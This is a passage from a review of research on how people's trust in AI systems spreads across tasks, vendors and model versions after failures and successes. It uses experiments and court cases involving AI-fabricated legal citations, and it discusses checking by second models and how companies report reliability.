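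The dispute is partly about whether the test measured the product that most voters use. A chatbot's website can add instructions and safeguards that the model lacks when a developer calls it through the API. The nonprofit's comparison is evidence that these additions made little difference, but it was an internal check, and Bot Mutiny gives no figures for it. Even if Anthropic is right, the API results could matter to people who use other companies' products built on Claude, because those products may lack the same safeguards.

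Vendors can also rank differently on another test of much the same subject. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that in a May test by the startup Forum AI, nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained a factual error. Grok had the highest rate, at nearly 52%. In the October test, which did not include Grok, Claude was the worst of the tools whose rates the nonprofit published. The tests covered different questions, and vendors may have updated their products in between.

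Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, which could hide shared failures. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another, it marks wrong answers as right if it would have made the same mistake. In their data, this made less accurate models look better than they were, especially models from the same vendor as the grader.

### One general ability

Users have reason to expect a model that fails at one task to fail at others if models that do badly on one task also tend to do badly on others. This pattern usually holds on standard tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten tests and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. If every test reflected this factor equally, scores on any two tests would correlate at about 0.75.

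*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an even larger figure, 90%, for 19 models on five tests. But it found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard general-knowledge test. Some of its correlations were based on as few as five models, so this exception is weak evidence that the two abilities are separate.

Earlier studies disagree about how many abilities language models have. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of 34 tasks that separated comprehension from language modeling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two. The paper also describes a 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac, which found one general ability that affected every test and another factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

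Models from the same vendor may also share particular strengths and weaknesses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one number per model predicts test scores well, but it also cites an analysis by Burnham that found a second pattern, "Claudiness". This pattern combines strong coding with weak vision and math, and it is common in Claude models. If a model with this profile makes a math error, that is weaker evidence of poor coding than it would be if scores depended only on general ability.

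These studies probably overstate the importance of general ability for most users, because they compare models of very different quality. Suppose a model's score on a task is the sum of its general ability and a separate skill specific to that task. Suppose also that, across all models, the standard deviation is 10 points for general ability and 5 for specific skill. Scores on two tasks then have a correlation of 0.80 (100 ÷ 125). Among leading models only, the standard deviation of general ability might be just 3 points, while that of specific skill is still 5. The correlation then falls to 0.26 (9 ÷ 34). A surprising failure by a leading model should therefore lower a user's expectations of it on other tasks by less than these studies imply.

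Even a model with strong general ability isn't equally accurate at everything. A user might expect chatbots to get 95% of grammar questions and 60% of travel questions right. If a new chatbot gets 60% of travel questions right, it has done as well as expected, so the user has no reason to trust it less on grammar. Only a difference from the expected accuracy should change the user's trust in the chatbot on other tasks.

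### When a fresh start is rational

A system's performance can vary between tasks and still be related across them. A student's marks may differ between physics and chemistry, yet a surprisingly bad mark in physics is a reason to lower expectations for chemistry. The variation between tasks that Biswas and colleagues cite therefore does not by itself justify their standard of a full reset.

A full reset is right if the user knows that the system's performance on the two tasks is unrelated, or already knows how accurate the system is on the new task. Participants in the three-task experiment knew neither when they started a new task. If they thought the correlation was about 0.3 and were equally uncertain about each task, they should have carried over about 30% of what they had learned, which is close to the third that they seem to have carried over. If they thought it was 0.75, they carried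 over too little. A reset is therefore a poor standard for judging their reasoning, though it can still be used to measure how much carry-over reduced their accuracy in that simulation.

Choice independence is a fairer standard for the farmers, who had already seen the AI's record on both crops. In the lawyer's example, direct evidence of this kind nearly erases the effect of A's error. With a correlation of 0.6, B's expected error rate after A's error was 15.4% instead of 11%. If B then gets 30 citations right in a row, its expected error rate falls to about 2.1%, compared with 2.0% if A had never made the error.

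The bilingual writers had less evidence to rely on when they changed languages. The same model wrote in both Spanish and English, so its weak Spanish was some evidence of weak English before they tried using it in English. After reading a few English drafts, they could judge its English directly, so they should have given the Spanish less weight.

Experience with a system can also make a reset more reasonable, even for a task the user has never tried. Someone who has used a model for months on many kinds of work already has a good idea of its general ability. For them, a new failure is more likely to reflect a weakness at one task, so it should change their expectations for other tasks only a little. Someone trying a new model should generalize more, because one failure may reveal a lot about its overall quality.

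Researchers could test whether people make this distinction by creating many simulated assistants, with a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 between their accuracy on two tasks. Each participant would try several assistants before trying a new one. If participants reason well, they should carry over more of their judgment from one task to the other when the correlation is higher. If they carry over about a third in every case, they are probably following a habit.

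## Whether failures spread further than successes, and for how long

The lawyer who saw model A invent a case would have learned much less from a correct citation. At a correlation of 0.6, the invented case raised model B's expected error rate by 4.4 points, while a correct citation from A would have lowered it by only about half a point. In both cases, the same share of the change in A's expected error rate, 60%, carries over to B.

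A failure can lower trust in other systems more than a success raises it, even if the failure spreads no further. A failure spreads further only if a larger share of the change in trust carries over to those systems. Studies that find users react strongly to the system that failed don't show this.

Trust also doesn't have to decline over time just because people react strongly to each failure. At the 11% error rate the lawyer first expected, correct citations are about eight times as common as wrong ones, so frequent small gains in trust can make up for occasional large losses. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people's trust in an AI system generally rose as they saw its accurate results, but fell on the next task if they had trusted the AI when it did worse than they did.

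### Stronger reactions to failure

In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, trust fell more after an automated system failed than it rose after the system succeeded. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) suggests a possible reason. People who trust a system expect its recommendations to be close to the truth, so one bad miss gives them reason to doubt it. People who distrust it expect its recommendations to vary widely and sometimes be accurate by luck, so they learn little from one accurate recommendation.

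The order of events can exaggerate the difference between the effects of failures and successes. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 participants rated their trust in a robot from 0 to 100 as it worked. Its first success raised average trust by roughly 15 points, to 76.5, and its first failure then lowered trust by 19.5 points. But the failure came just after a success, when trust was high and had more room to drop.

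People sometimes adjust their trust more after an AI's successes than after its failures. *Learning to Trust* (2026) estimated how quickly people changed their general trust in AI systems that misstated their own confidence. When the AI was overconfident, people learned faster from its wrong answers (a rate of 0.46) than from its right ones (0.29). When it was underconfident, they learned much faster from its right answers (0.51) than from its wrong ones (0.14). They seem to have given more weight to whichever outcome was more informative about the AI. Someone who expects little of a chatbot may likewise learn more from a success than from another failure.

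In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed their three-task experiment and found that participants left their estimate of the assistant's accuracy unchanged after 67% of its answers. When they did change it, the changes were close to what Bayesian updating prescribes. This comparison overstates how responsive people were, because it excludes every case in which they didn't respond. But it suggests that the overall average of half the Bayesian rate combines many unchanged estimates with a smaller number of substantial changes.

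Participants were also somewhat more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer than after an equally surprising right one. They may have been more sensitive to failures, but Biswas and colleagues point out that high estimates have little room to rise, and that people may not bother to report small changes.

Failures could seem to spread further than successes if people don't report small changes in their estimates. Suppose the lawyer reports a new estimate only if it changes by at least one percentage point. The lawyer would report the change in B's expected error rate after A's invented case, but not the smaller change after A's correct citation. A researcher would see spillover only from the failure, even though the same share of the change in A's estimate carried over to B in both cases.

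### Studies that measured both directions

Few experiments measure how far both failures and successes spread. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) did so with 32 people and two machines, a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. Participants watched each machine either succeed at two tasks or fail at two tasks. Before and after watching, they rated their trust in the machine on three other tasks.

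Watching the robot succeed or fail at one task changed people's trust in it on other tasks, even tasks of a different kind. For example, watching it pick up a cup could change people's trust in its ability to cross a room. The changes were larger for similar tasks. But participants rated their trust in the robot on the watched tasks only after watching, so we can't calculate what share of the change in trust carried over to other tasks, or whether that share was larger for failures.

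Successes spread more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. After people watched the car succeed at one task, their trust in it on an easier task differed from their trust on the watched task by 1.25 points on a 7-point scale. For a harder task, the difference was 2.43 points. Failures seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks, but this result was not statistically significant. Both patterns fit the idea that people judge machines by human standards of difficulty. If so, a success on a hard task may spread further than a failure on one.

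The survey by Vafa and colleagues suggests that failures have a larger effect than successes. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, their trained BERT model predicted a 46% chance that people would change their expectations about one question after seeing a wrong answer to the other, compared with 32% after a right answer. But the survey didn't measure how well people expected the AI to do on a second try at the question they had seen it answer. Wrong answers may simply have changed people's opinion of the AI more, with the same share of that change carrying over to the other question. The percentages also count small and large changes equally, so they could partly reflect people's reluctance to report small improvements.

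The small study of bilingual writers found signs of spillover from both good and bad experiences, but its estimates are too uncertain to compare the two.

A pleasant experience with one chatbot may do little for AI's wider reputation. *First Interactions with Generative Chatbots Shape Local but Not Global Sentiments*, by Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, reports an experiment with 220 participants in April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. Some participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The researchers also asked about AI in medicine, recruitment and government. As the title indicates, the conversation affected feelings closely tied to the chatbot but not views of AI more broadly. The experiment compared having a conversation with having none, rather than a good conversation with a bad one, so the effects of a bad conversation might have spread no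 further.

Other experiments measured only how failures spread. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the spread of confident errors, and Manoli and colleagues included no version of their story in which the assistant did something admirable.

A fair test would use failures and successes that are equally surprising. Researchers could show everyone a system that gets half its answers right, so that people expect about 50% accuracy. The next few answers would all be correct for some participants and all wrong for the rest. Participants would estimate the accuracy of that system and of a second one before and after seeing these answers. If the wrong answers lowered the two estimates by 20 and 10 points, while the correct answers raised them by 20 and 5, failures would have spread further, because the second estimate changed by 50% as much as the first after failures and 25% as much after successes.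 If the correct answers instead raised the estimates by 10 and 5 points, people would have reacted more strongly to failure, but it would have spread no further than success.

### Recovery with experience

People can return to an algorithm after one bad error if it then does well. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had 87 people in Britain play the manager of a flood-protection organization. In each of ten rounds, participants forecast a river's water level, saw a second forecast, and could then revise their own. Some believed the second forecast came from an algorithm and others believed it came from a human expert, but both groups saw the same numbers. The second forecast in round one was so bad that following it cost participants 30% of their starting money, but those in the other nine rounds were good.

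The researchers measured how far participants moved toward the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average was 0.36. Immediately after the bad forecast, reliance on the algorithm changed no differently from reliance on the expert. Between the second round and the tenth, however, reliance on the algorithm increased by 0.28 or 0.32 more than reliance on the expert, depending on whether the researchers adjusted for participants' initial expectations. Only the larger figure was statistically significant.

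This result is encouraging, but it may not show recovery from the error. Every participant received the bad forecast, so we can't tell whether reliance on a good algorithm would have grown without it. The error also came in the first round, before participants had built up trust from experience. And they may have recognized the bad forecast as unusual because they could see each advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods, a record that chatbot users rarely have.

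In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* (Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, 2022), 401 people made financial predictions outside the laboratory over 18 days, with advice from an algorithm or a human. When the advice was inaccurate, people used the algorithm's advice less than the human's throughout the period, but the difference was large at first and then tended to shrink.

People may have formed a poor opinion of the algorithm early and then had little reason to lower it further, so the fading doesn't necessarily mean that they forgave it. Chacon and colleagues describe the penalty as logarithmic, meaning that it changes quickly and then levels off, and half of the change over 18 days would occur by about the fourth day. They conclude that first impressions matter and that inaccurate algorithms are more likely than equally inaccurate people to get a bad reputation.

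The two studies are compatible because they concern different track records. Leffrang and colleagues' algorithm made one large error and then performed well, while Chacon and colleagues tested the effect of inaccurate advice over many days. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* summarizes earlier research in which trust settled as people became familiar with a system. Users may keep trusting a system after an occasional error if their trust settled while it was performing well, but trust may be hard to rebuild if it settled after a period of poor performance.

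An apology or explanation can speed up the recovery of trust, at least with robots. In the experiment with 30 participants, a sad face and an apology restored 44% of the trust lost after the first failure and 38% after the second. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot broke participants' trust and gave an explanation to only one of two groups of 19. By the end, trust had almost returned to its earlier level in that group (7.89) but was lower in the other (6.21).

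These responses help more with some faults than others. According to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people trusted a robot more if it showed awareness that it had failed to grasp an object, but showing awareness made no significant difference when the robot had frozen. Participants considered freezing less serious, so it may have reduced their trust less in the first place.

### The ability to learn

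People may forgive an error sooner if they think the system can learn from it. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) tested this with 286 people who forecast students' grades over 12 rounds. Half were told that their advice came from a rule-based "algorithmic" system, and half from a self-learning "AI" system. Both groups received the same forecasts, which were nearly perfect except for one large error in the sixth round.

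After the error, trust averaged 67 out of 100 for the "AI" and 57 for the "algorithm". Over the next six rounds, trust rose by about 2.4 points per round for the AI and 1.6 for the algorithm. Participants also rated the algorithm as more likely to make a similar error again, by about 1.1 points on a 7-point scale.

Some of the ten-point gap may have existed before the error. In a second experiment, 657 people forecast the prices of stocks or cryptocurrencies, and the gap after the error was smaller, 67 against 63. This gap remained significant after Candrian and Scherer adjusted for trust in the round before the error, so the description seems to have affected how people reacted.

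This result complicates Dai and colleagues' explanation that people generalize AI errors because they believe AI can't learn. People may think AI learns less well than humans but better than a fixed set of rules. If so, the word "algorithm" in the government studies could have made failures seem more permanent than "AI" would have.

The labels changed trust without any real learning, so a vendor could use them to win back trust it hadn't earned. If a system doesn't qualify as AI, Candrian and Scherer recommend explaining the error instead. In their third experiment, explaining the error removed the difference between the labels. Real improvement can also help. In research by Berger and colleagues, people relied more on an algorithm after seeing it improve.

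These experiments measured trust in the system that erred. To test whether seeing a system learn also limits the spread of distrust to other systems, researchers would need to show people one system correcting its fault and then ask how much they trust another. People might conclude that AI systems in general can improve, or only that the one they watched can.

### New versions

A chatbot can use a correction within a conversation, but the model behind it usually improves only when the vendor releases a new version. Users must then decide how much their experience with the old version still applies.

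Suppose a user has seen a model get 80 citations right and 20 wrong, and then a new version comes out. If they treat it as the same system, ten correct citations raise its expected accuracy only from 80% to 82%. If they count the old record as ten observations instead of 100, the same ten citations raise it to 90%. Giving the old record less weight also helps users notice an update that makes the product worse. Ten wrong citations would then lower the expected accuracy to 40%, compared with 73% if the old record kept its full weight. The right weight depends on how much the two versions have in common.

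*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment, published by Yaniv and Kleinberger in 2000, in which participants first received either accurate or inaccurate recommendations, and later both groups received recommendations of average quality. People who started with accurate advice reduced their reliance more than those who started with inaccurate advice increased theirs. The parallel with AI updates is rough, but if users react to them in the same way, a vendor will lose more trust from a bad update than it gains from a good one. However, a new model often comes with a new name and a claim that it is better, which may prompt users to reconsider.

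A panel that followed the same users across a model release could test this. Participants would estimate every month how accurate their usual chatbot, a competitor's chatbot and AI in general are on a few tasks, while researchers measured the chatbots' real accuracy. Users of a product that hadn't changed would serve as a comparison group, since people's opinions also change with practice and news. With the vendor's help, researchers could tell only a random half of the users that the model was new. Any difference between the halves would come from the announcement rather than from better answers.

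The panel would need to keep surveying people who stopped using AI. Otherwise, trust could seem to recover just because the most disappointed users had left. Researchers could offer some of these former users, chosen at random, a month's access to a current model, then compare their expectations with those of the rest. If subscribers trust AI more than free users do, it may be because they use better models, or they may have subscribed because they already trusted it. Offering paid subscriptions to randomly chosen free users would help to separate these explanations.

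Researchers could also use the panel to study an update that made a product worse, especially if the vendor later restored the old model. The restored model would be as accurate as before, so if its users still trusted it less than users of unchanged products trusted theirs, the bad update would probably have caused a lasting loss of trust.

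## What too much and too little generalization cost

People can generalize too much or too little from an AI's failures and successes. In the law office, the colleague who gives up AI after one invented citation generalizes too much from a failure and loses a tool that wrote good summaries. A lawyer who switches to a competitor's chatbot and stops checking citations generalizes too little from the failure and may run into the same fault again. A lawyer who trusts a chatbot's case law because she admires its summaries generalizes too much from a success. One who still rereads every grammar correction after months without a mistake generalizes too little from a success and wastes time.

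### Counting the errors

Suppose an office has two kinds of work, X and Y, with 1,000 items of each. An AI system gets 20% of X and 2% of Y wrong, while a person gets 8% of each wrong. The table shows how many errors the office makes under three policies.

| Policy | Errors on X | Errors on Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Y only | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No AI | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| AI for everything | 200 | 20 | 220 |

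The office makes the fewest errors if it uses AI only for Y. If it avoids AI altogether because the AI failed on X, it makes 60 more errors. If it also uses AI for X because the AI succeeded on Y, it makes 120 more errors.

Trusting AI too little can cause more errors than trusting it too widely. Each Y item that the office takes away from the AI adds 0.06 errors on average, and each X item that it hands over adds 0.12. Rejecting AI entirely therefore causes more errors than using it for everything if the office has more than twice as much Y as X. With 3,000 Y items and 1,000 X items, the office would make 320 errors without AI, 260 with AI for everything and 140 with AI for Y only.

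Some errors also do more harm than others. If X is legal research and Y is proofreading, one error on X might do as much harm as ten on Y. Using AI for everything would then be the worst policy again, even with three times as much Y.

The office could also let the AI do X and have a person check the results. If the checker catches three-quarters of the AI's 200 errors, 50 remain, fewer than the 80 a person working alone would make. So the AI's success on Y does the most damage when it leads people to stop checking X.

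At five minutes an item, checking 1,000 items takes about 83 hours. Those hours could turn up 200 errors on X, at 25 minutes each, but only 20 on Y, at more than four hours each. Four hours is too long to spend finding a misplaced comma, but not an invented court decision that could lose a client the case. In any case, courts expect lawyers to check every citation, whatever tool it came from.

### Invented cases after the first fines

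Fabricated legal citations are the best-documented example of a fault that people kept encountering in new places. In June 2023, a New York judge in *Mata v. Avianca* ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such errors, lists a few earlier incidents, but *Mata* was the first to attract wide publicity.

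One of the lawyers had assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine" and could not make up cases, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Five months after the fine, Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's personal lawyer, made the same assumption about another company's chatbot, Google Bard. To support a request to end his supervised release early, he sent his lawyer cases from Bard that turned out not to exist. Cohen told the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2024) that he had thought Bard was a "super-charged search engine" and had not realized that, like ChatGPT, it could produce citations that only looked real.

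Cohen seems to have failed to generalize from one vendor to another, though he may have heard about ChatGPT's invented cases only afterwards, in which case he had nothing to generalize from.

### Products made for lawyers

Lawyers might also think that general chatbots invent citations but specialist legal products don't. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed defense lawyer had his staff create the first draft of a brief with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw, and then spent six hours adding to it. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found that three quotations did not appear in the cited sources and that the brief misdescribed two real decisions.

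The lawyer, who had practiced for 40 years, told the court that he was "not familiar" with CoCounsel. He did not say he had thought it safer than ChatGPT, so we can't be sure that its maker's reputation misled him. The judges warned that the risk remains even when a tool comes from a trusted legal technology provider.

The insurance case *Lacey v. State Farm* also involved specialist tools. The US District Court for the Central District of California (2025) had appointed a special master, an outside lawyer who handles part of a case for the judge, to settle a dispute over confidential documents. The ABA Journal reports that one of the lawyers suing State Farm prepared an outline partly with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, then passed it to colleagues without mentioning the tools. The special master found the authorities cited in the resulting brief persuasive until he looked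 them up and found that some did not exist. He wrote that he had almost included them in a judicial order.

The colleagues didn't know AI was involved, so they didn't under-generalize. Lawyers on the insurer's side had the same problem in August 2026. Capriel (2026) reports in *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations* that a firm representing State Farm admitted citing nonexistent cases in its pretrial motions.

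Specialist products also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which legal tools that look up sources before answering still hallucinated 17–33% of the time. A lawyer who had blamed only ChatGPT for hallucinations would have expected a rate near zero. Vendors have probably improved these tools since that research.

Court decisions rarely identify the AI tool. Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database in October 2026, and only 117 named a tool. About 57 of those named ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 named Claude, and 30 to 40 named products sold to lawyers. These counts don't show which tools produce the most fabrications, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each one.

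### Why the filings continued

According to Vaquill AI, there were 4 American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by October 12. The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by late October (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

This growth could have happened even if lawyers learned from the early cases, because many more of them now use AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If ten times as many lawyers used AI and the share of them who filed invented citations fell by half, there would still be five times as many cases. Also, most of the cases worldwide involve people representing themselves, who may never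 have heard of the earlier fines.

The number of new cases has recently begun to fall. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 cases worldwide by November 2026, with 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The 117 cases in the first 54 days of the fourth quarter suggest about 200 for the full quarter, though courts and the database may take time to catch up with recent filings. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, so it is weak evidence that users have become more careful.

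Some of the remaining errors may also be harder to find. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a federal appeals court decision, Elrod (2026) observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations from real cases. A judge can find out in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find out that a quotation from it is false.

Lawyers facing a penalty have a reason to plead ignorance, so their explanations are not always reliable. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided by the California Court of Appeal in September 2025, a lawyer said he had not known that AI could fabricate legal authority. The judges believed him but still fined him $10,000, partly because the press had discussed the problem for years. The lawyer in *Fletcher* first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" for 16 false quotations. Elrod and her colleagues didn't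 believe her, concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief, and fined her $2,500.

Steven Feldman represented one of several defendants in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, which Judge Failla decided in February 2026. A lawyer for another defendant had warned him about nonexistent cases in his brief. When the judge demanded an explanation, Feldman contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, using a quotation that does not appear in that decision. He then submitted another brief with a false citation. Ignorance can't explain his failure to check, because he knew about *Mata* and had seen the same fault in his own work.

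Feldman told the court that he had given up an expensive legal database and had no time to go to a law library. Cohen also lacked access to Westlaw, and the firm in the 2023 case had only limited access to federal decisions. People in this position may rely on AI without much trusting it, because checking is harder for them than for a lawyer with a full subscription. Warnings about other vendors' models would do little to help them, but free tools for looking up cases, such as those Hicks describes, might help more.

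The court record shows the same fault recurring across vendors, but not how often under-generalization was the reason. That explanation fits Cohen's case fairly well and Feldman's badly.

The same fault has spread from law to science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were hallucinated. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them. Anyone who had followed the court cases had good reason to check an AI-assisted bibliography, because legal filings and bibliographies both require exact references to real documents.

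### Asking a second model

A cautious user might ask another company's model to check the first one's work. The lawyer in *Noland* used ChatGPT to improve his briefs and then ran them through other AI platforms to look for errors. He did not read the final versions before filing them. Twenty-one of the 23 quotations from court decisions in his opening brief were fabricated.

In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mixon (2025) identifies the checkers as Claude, Gemini and Grok and writes that the platforms "amplified each other's fabrications". Using four vendors didn't prevent the sanction, but it's hard to tell whether the checkers added errors of their own or only missed ChatGPT's.

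A second model can be less useful as a check than users expect if both models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a court decision exists, and each gets 10% wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 10 questions. If the second model is wrong on 40% of the questions the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 40.

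| Result for 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Second model errs 40% of the time when the first does |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 810 | 840 |
| One right and one wrong | 180 | 120 |
| Both models wrong | 10 | 40 |

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so the user sees the models agree and misses the error. Someone who assumes the models err independently expects 10 hidden errors but gets 40. The assumed 40% implies an error correlation of 0.33, a little below the averages Chen measured among recent models, so it is not especially pessimistic.

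The second model still cuts the number of the first model's errors that get through from 100 to 40, as long as the user investigates all 120 disagreements. But it does harm if it replaces a better check. A lawyer who looks up every case might miss only 5 of the 100 errors, but would miss 40 by asking a second model instead.

More rounds of AI review don't necessarily solve the problem. Feldman testified that he had put his brief through three rounds, first with the research tool vLex, then with the citation checker Paxton AI, and then with AI again. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. He suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors, but Failla found this account incoherent and concluded that he had generated the citations with AI and never verified them, so we can't be sure how thorough the three reviews were. The other defendant's lawyer found at least 13 nonexistent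 cases within two days of the filing.

A search of real court records is a better check for invented cases because its errors have a different cause. A database may be missing cases, but it doesn't invent plausible ones. The lawyer still has to read the case to catch a false quotation or a misdescribed ruling.

### Costs in court and in the laboratory

Relying on invented citations has cost people money. According to Vaquill AI, 158 of the American entries involving lawyers include a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. These sums mix penalties with legal fees, and they leave out lost clients and damaged reputations.

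These mistakes often harm other people too. Feldman's client lost by default, without a ruling on its defense. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal and ordered a replacement to write new briefs, which further delayed the client's challenge to a prison sentence. Opposing lawyers can also lose money. In *Noland*, they had not noticed the false quotations, and the California Court of Appeal declined to make the other side pay their fees. The ABA Journal reports that courts have begun to admonish lawyers who miss fake citations in an opponent's filings.

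All these harms come from errors that somebody caught. The court record doesn't show how many invented citations went unnoticed, or what share of AI-assisted filings contained any. We also can't tell from it whether a lawyer who filed invented cases generalized too little from earlier scandals, dismissing them as ChatGPT's problem, or too much from how well the tool wrote.

The evidence on people rejecting useful tools comes mostly from experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants bet on the worse forecaster, and some of the farmers lost a little money by not delegating the easy crop. The finding of lower uptake of public benefits is based only on what people said they would do, and the evidence for all-or-nothing adoption comes from a theoretical model and a laboratory test. Lee and See's example of paper mills is real, but we can't infer from it what an office loses by rejecting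 a chatbot.

Needless checking is the least studied of the four errors. The experiments on trust mostly recorded whether people used an AI system's answers, not how long they spent verifying them. Court records don't show the lost time either, because courts don't fine lawyers for spending time on work that AI could have done safely. A managing partner who reads only about fines may therefore conclude that caution has no downside. A firm could measure the downside by randomly assigning routine work to be done with or without AI, then counting the errors and the hours.

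## How companies can report the reliability of each model

After a failure, a company can tell users how far the fault extends, and its message may affect which other systems they distrust. Researchers have tested few such messages, but two seemed to limit the spread of distrust in the experiments on government algorithms.

### Different contractors and human oversight

In Study 3, Longoni and colleagues gave 403 people the story from Study 2, in which an algorithm or a person in Michigan miscalculates unemployment benefits. They told half the participants that the algorithms or people doing this work in different states had little in common. For algorithms, the reason given was that states hire different contractors to train them. The table shows participants' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how likely errors were in Arkansas.

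| Message | Algorithm will err | Person will err |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about differences | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Little in common between states | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The message cut the gap between algorithms and people from 0.89 points to 0.19, a gap that could be due to chance. In a separate check with 200 people, it lowered ratings of how similar the algorithms were from 5.34 to 2.63. Expected errors fell much less than perceived similarity, perhaps because everyone in the main study had also read that 35–40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate. That gave them a reason to expect errors from any system, however different it was from Michigan's.

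A chatbot vendor can't honestly copy this message after a competitor's failure, because leading models from different companies make many of the same errors. Claiming that they have little in common would make users too trusting. A vendor could instead describe a specific difference and its measured effect, for example that its product searches a database of court decisions before answering and invents fewer cases as a result. Nobody has tested whether this message works as well. Participants in Study 3 also had no reason to suspect a sales pitch, whereas customers might suspect one from a vendor.

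Study 5 tested how human oversight affects expectations of failure. After reading about a failed disability benefits algorithm in Michigan, some of the 304 participants rated an algorithm that would make the final decisions in Ohio, and others rated one that would make a first calculation and leave the decision to a person. Expected failure averaged 5.39 for the algorithm alone and 4.30 for the algorithm with a person. A third group, which read about a person's failure and rated another person, averaged 4.60.

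Longoni and colleagues conclude that oversight stops people from treating the system as part of an out-group of machines. A simpler explanation is that people expect a second check to catch some errors. They could judge Ohio's algorithm by Michigan's failure just as much as they would without oversight, and still expect fewer wrong decisions to get through. The study can't separate these explanations, because no participants rated a person whose work a second person would check.

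The oversight in Study 5 also applied to the second system, so the result supports a message from an agency that has not failed and where a person makes the decisions. It doesn't show what happens when the organization that failed promises to add oversight.

### Supervision after a company's own failure

Srinivasan and Abi tested that promise with 368 people, again using the Fiat Chrysler recall. Participants read that either an algorithm or employees had caused the defect, and then that the company would increase either human or technological supervision of its manufacturing. The table shows average attitudes toward the brand on a 7-point scale.

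| Cause of the defect | More human supervision | More technological supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.13 | 4.71 |
| Employees | 4.63 | 4.15 |

People thought better of the company when the remedy matched the cause. Srinivasan and Abi therefore advise companies not to publicize human supervision after an algorithm's error, though they acknowledge that such supervision may fix the algorithm.

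Everyone in this experiment read about one of the two remedies, so it can't show whether either was better than announcing neither. In the researchers' earlier study of the same recall, which didn't test these remedies, the brand scored 4.59 after the algorithm's error. That is close to its score with technological supervision and well above its score with human supervision. This suggests that promising human supervision hurt the brand, but the comparison is loose because the two studies had different participants.

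The advice doesn't necessarily contradict Study 5, because the experiments measured different things. Longoni and colleagues asked how likely another state's system was to make mistakes, while Srinivasan and Abi asked how people felt about a company that had already made one. Someone could expect human supervision to make the next car safer and still think less of Fiat Chrysler, perhaps because the promise of supervision makes them wonder why nobody was supervising before.

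A company that wants users to have accurate expectations should mention human supervision if it reduces errors, even if that hurts the company's image. It should also measure the reduction and report it. A lawyer who learns only that people now review a tool's citations can't tell whether the reviewers catch a tenth of the invented cases or nearly all of them.

### Apologies from a chatbot

The first message a user receives after an error often comes from the chatbot. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of apology. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory one added the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one acknowledged the harm to the user. The 162 participants read scripted conversations in which a chatbot got the time of a booking wrong, suggested teaching or nursing to a woman who preferred engineering, or cited an article that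 did not exist. They saw two apologies at a time and chose the one they preferred.

Participants preferred explanations overall and for the booking error. For the biased career advice, they preferred empathy, partly because some thought the explanation, which mentioned biases in the training data, sounded like an excuse. Explanations also ranked first for the invented citation, but none of the differences there was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

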